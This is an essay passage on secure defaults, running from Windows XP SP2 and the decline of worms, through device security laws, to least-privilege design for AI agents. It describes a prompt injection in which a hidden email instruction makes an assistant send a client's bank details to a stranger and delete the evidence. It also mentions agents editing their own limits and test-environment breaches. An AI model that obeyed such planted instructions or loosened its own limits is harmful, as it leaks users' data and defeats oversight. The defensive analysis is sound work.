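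Microsoft distributed 106 million copies of Service Pack 2 in two months, enough for about 40 percent of XP users, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft 106 Million Downloads of Windows XP SP2* (2004). By July 2005 it had distributed 218 million. In *Windows XP SP2 Penetration Hits 60 Percent*, Bekker (2005) used an analyst's estimate to calculate that this was 59 copies for every 100 installations of XP. Companies were much slower to adopt it. After customers complained, Microsoft let them block automatic delivery for eight months. Shortly before that period ended in April 2005, a study found the service pack on only 24 percent of XP computers, according to eWeek's *Push Is Coming to Shove for XP SP2 Deployment*.

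Administrators had reasons to hesitate over patches. Jenkins and colleagues cite a survey of 50 administrators, who estimated on average that 8.6 percent of patches caused problems. A Windows 10 update in 2018 deleted users' documents. Automatic installation spreads a bad patch as efficiently as a good one, so a company with many machines has reason to test patches first. Households usually can't test patches, so the automatic default is clearly better for them.

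### From 5 to 90 percent

The figure most often quoted for the success of automatic updates is a rise in the share of up-to-date machines from 5 to 90 percent. Halstead and Righetti took it from Jenkins and colleagues, who took it from *Planet Scale Software Updates*, a study by Microsoft researchers Gkantsidis, Karagiannis and colleagues. The study reports both percentages, but for different groups of computers.

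The 5 percent figure comes from a single download server that about 70,000 internet addresses contacted over a few days in August 2004 and January 2005. Most of these addresses belonged to people downloading Service Pack 2 manually. The files they requested showed which version they had been running, and fewer than 5 percent had all the latest patches. About 60 percent were still on the original release of XP.

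The 90 percent figure comes from January 2006, when Microsoft's update servers were receiving about 300 million requests a day, nearly all of them automatic. Fewer than 10 percent of the computers that sent requests needed a patch. Computers with updates turned off sent no requests and were not counted, so the figure applies only to machines using the update service, not to all Windows machines.

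Patching speed is a better measure of the improvement. When Microsoft released a security patch during the three-day January study, the share of these computers without it fell below 20 percent by the end of that day. After Code Red in 2001, the patched share of infected machines grew by about 1.5 percent a day. These groups also differ, since Code Red's victims were people who had not patched, but the gap is so large that the new default must explain much of it.

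The benefit varied by country. For one patch in 2005, about 90 percent of the users who downloaded it in the United States and Japan had the previous version of the file, compared with 50 to 70 percent in China and France. Gkantsidis and colleagues suspected that users in China and France had slower connections and spent less time online, which can keep a download from finishing even when it starts by default.

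### Why major worms became rarer

Halstead and Righetti use Tom Johansmeyer's list of major worms, which has 13 from 1999 to 2004 and only four from 2005 to 2023. They think the decline is real, even though the damage claims behind the list are unreliable, because they found no reason for the amount of exaggeration to have changed over time.

Ten of the first 13 worms on the list spread at least partly by email, but only one of the last four did. Worms that needed no action by the user fell from four in six years to three in the next 19. (Nimda spread both ways and counts in each group.) The yearly rate therefore dropped by about 97 percent for email worms and about 76 percent for worms that needed no user action. These numbers are small, but they suggest that Microsoft's firewall was not the main reason for the decline, because a firewall does not stop a worm that arrives in mail the user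 has asked for.

Better handling of email probably explains more of the fall. Microsoft introduced a new mail filter in 2003 and reported the next year that it caught over 90 percent of unwanted messages. The filter was also a default, because the mail provider ran it for everyone.

Home routers helped against the other worms. A router lets several computers share one internet address, and it normally discards outside messages that none of them requested. Gkantsidis and colleagues found that about 62 percent of the users in their 2006 data were at addresses that more than two computers appeared to share. That figure includes some company networks and dial-up services as well as home routers, but many people had evidently gained some protection from equipment they had bought for another purpose.

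There is also some direct evidence that Service Pack 2's new defaults helped, though it comes from one small worm and cannot settle the matter. In August 2005 the Zotob worm caused trouble at several American media companies. Mail & Guardian's *Windows wake-up call* (2005) reported that it affected only unpatched machines running Windows 2000, an older system that had not received the new defaults.

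The remaining explanation is that attackers lost interest in worms that drew attention. F-Secure's *News from the Lab* (2005) described a worm called Myfip that stole documents and hid itself from the list of running programs. Later criminal groups learned that attention was risky. Russia rarely prosecutes such groups, but it arrested members of one, DarkSide, after its attack on an American fuel pipeline caused a diplomatic dispute.

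Profit cannot be the whole explanation. Only about a quarter of the 17 worms clearly had a financial motive, and several seem to have come from people showing off their skill. Such people were still around after 2005, but Halstead and Righetti conclude that they could no longer write a worm that worked. They cite a study in which the average effort behind a piece of malicious software rose from about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018. Safer defaults, including mail filters and routers, were therefore probably the main cause of the decline. Nobody can say how much each default contributed, because they all spread within a few years of one another.

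### Laws that require safe defaults

Microsoft changed its defaults because worms were damaging its business. Insecure defaults did less damage to the business of companies that made cheap cameras, as the Mirai botnet showed in 2016, so governments began to set minimum security rules.

California's law, in force since January 2020, requires connected devices to have reasonable security. A device that people can log in to from outside its local network meets this standard if each unit has its own password or the owner must set a new one before first use. Britain's rules, in force since April 2024, ban universal and easily guessed passwords. They also require the manufacturer to name a contact for reports of flaws and to state how long it will supply security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

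The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers software as well as devices. It requires manufacturers to deliver products with a secure default configuration and, normally, to install security updates automatically unless the user opts out. The duty to report flaws that attackers are exploiting applies from September 2026, and most of the act's other requirements apply from December 2027.

There is little evidence that these laws work. The number of devices infected with Mirai had fallen by more than four fifths before any of the laws took effect, so a later decline would not prove much. The laws also apply to new products, while old ones stay in use for years. In late 2025, researchers found a botnet called Kimwolf on around two million devices, many of them in countries that none of these laws cover. Most were cheap Android TV boxes, many of which had come with a remote-control service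 open and no password. A password rule is still worth having because it costs manufacturers little and fixes the weakness that Mirai first used, but it only helps when manufacturers comply.

### What a safe default means for an agent

In *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35*, Downes lists two lessons from the 1988 worm that apply directly to AI agents: check every request for access, and separate privileges so that one break-in does not give access to everything. Giving an agent its user's password follows neither lesson, because the agent can then do whatever the user can.

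Least privilege would give the agent access only to what its task requires. The agent also needs a credential separate from the user's that expires when the task should be finished. If somebody steals this credential, it soon stops working, which is the advantage Spafford saw in Kerberos. The user can also cancel it without locking herself out, and nobody has to remember to withdraw it, as people at Stanford had to.

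The agent must not be able to change its own limits, so ordinary software outside its reach should enforce them. A person who never opens the settings menu will leave a default alone, but an agent with access to the command line may edit its own settings file if a limit gets in the way of its task.

A service also needs a way to tell when it is dealing with an agent and who is responsible for it. An agent can attach a digital signature to its requests, which the service checks against a key the agent's operator has published. In 2025 OpenAI introduced such signatures for ChatGPT's agent. Signatures would help a service admit known agents and refuse or restrict the rest. They would have been little use to Hugging Face in July 2026, because agents that break in through a flaw need not sign anything. A signature also proves only where a request came from, and an honest company's agent may still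 be following a stranger's instruction.

Tests of dangerous abilities need a stricter default, a network with no route to the internet. Researchers can copy in the software a test requires beforehand. Any attempt to contact the outside is then a reason to stop the test, because there is no legitimate traffic to confuse it with. Monitoring unused addresses worked for Code Red for the same reason. A closed network makes some tests less realistic, but the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show the danger of a forgotten or poorly guarded connection.

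### An email assistant with broad and narrow access

Suppose a consultant has 20,000 stored messages and receives 40 more a day. She wants an assistant to summarise the new ones each morning and draft replies. The quickest way to set it up is to give it full access to her account. It can then read, send and delete any message until she remembers to disconnect it.

An AI assistant might be able to search and delete its user's 20,000 messages and send new ones in her name. If a message arrives with a hidden instruction to find her clients' bank details and send them to a stranger, and the model follows it, nothing else will stop the assistant from sending the details and deleting the evidence.

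With narrow access, the assistant has its own credential, which lasts an hour and covers only the past day's mail. It can save drafts but cannot send or delete anything, and it cannot open web links, because those could also carry information out. If the same message fools the same model, the assistant can search only 40 messages, or 0.2 percent of the total. The most it can do with what it finds is write a draft to the stranger, which the consultant would have to send herself.

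The instruction could still make the assistant write a misleading summary or leave out an urgent message. The newest mail may also be the most sensitive, since it can contain login codes that are still valid. The ban on sending therefore protects her more than the limit on reading does. The programmer Simon Willison has called the combination of private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out a "lethal trifecta". This assistant needs the first two to do its job, so its designer has to remove the third.

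### Current products and standards

The leading coding agents had some of these limits in early 2026. Anthropic's Claude Code asked by default before it changed a file or ran most commands. OpenAI's Codex could edit files in its working folder but had no network access unless the user allowed it. ChatGPT's agent asked for confirmation before steps such as a purchase. OpenClaw, by contrast, ran commands on its owner's computer with the owner's rights unless the owner set up a closed environment for it. Companies change these settings often, and users can usually loosen them.

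In January 2026, NIST's AI centre asked the public how to secure agents. In February, NIST announced a programme of agent standards, and its cybersecurity centre proposed work on how agents should prove their identity and receive permissions. The proposal draws largely on methods that companies already use for other software. This is sensible because short-lived credentials, for example, do not depend on how a language model works. NIST's standards are voluntary, so the Cyber Resilience Act may do more to change the defaults of agents that companies sell as software in Europe. However, the Act largely exempts open-source projects that nobody sells, and it does not cover many online services.

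### Objections to limiting agents

People use agents to save work, and every limit takes away some of that benefit. The consultant's narrow assistant, for example, cannot clear her inbox while she sleeps. This objection is serious because users will turn off a limit they find too annoying, as Spafford's doubts about removing trusted hosts and the companies that put off Service Pack 2 show. SSH succeeded largely because it kept the convenience that people valued. Limits on agents can similarly preserve convenience by setting a safe boundary within which an agent can do more without asking. Anthropic reported in 2025 that confining Claude Code to chosen files and network addresses reduced its requests for permission by 84 percent in internal use.

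People also stop reading requests for permission. Anthropic has reported that Claude Code's users approve 93 percent of requests. That may be because most requests are harmless, but someone who has clicked "yes" fifty times in a morning is unlikely to study the next one. Approval works best when it is reserved for a few acts that are hard to undo, such as sending money or deleting files. For a payment, ordinary software should take the recipient and amount from the pending action and show them in the request, because an agent that has been fooled may describe the action wrongly. A company should not treat a careless click as proof that the user accepted the risk. That would repeat the mistake of blaming administrators in 1988 for settings their vendors had chosen.

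None of these defaults stops prompt injection, but they are worth adopting because it has no complete fix. In 1988 Keith Bostic suggested renaming the compiler because the worm needed it, however it had got in. Narrow access protects the consultant in the same way, by limiting the damage even if nobody recognises the malicious message. It can still fail if the software that enforces it has a flaw, as OpenAI's test environment did. It also restrains only agents whose owners accept it, so an attacker who runs his own agent will leave the limits off. Protection against that agent depends on how little the machines it reaches accept by default.
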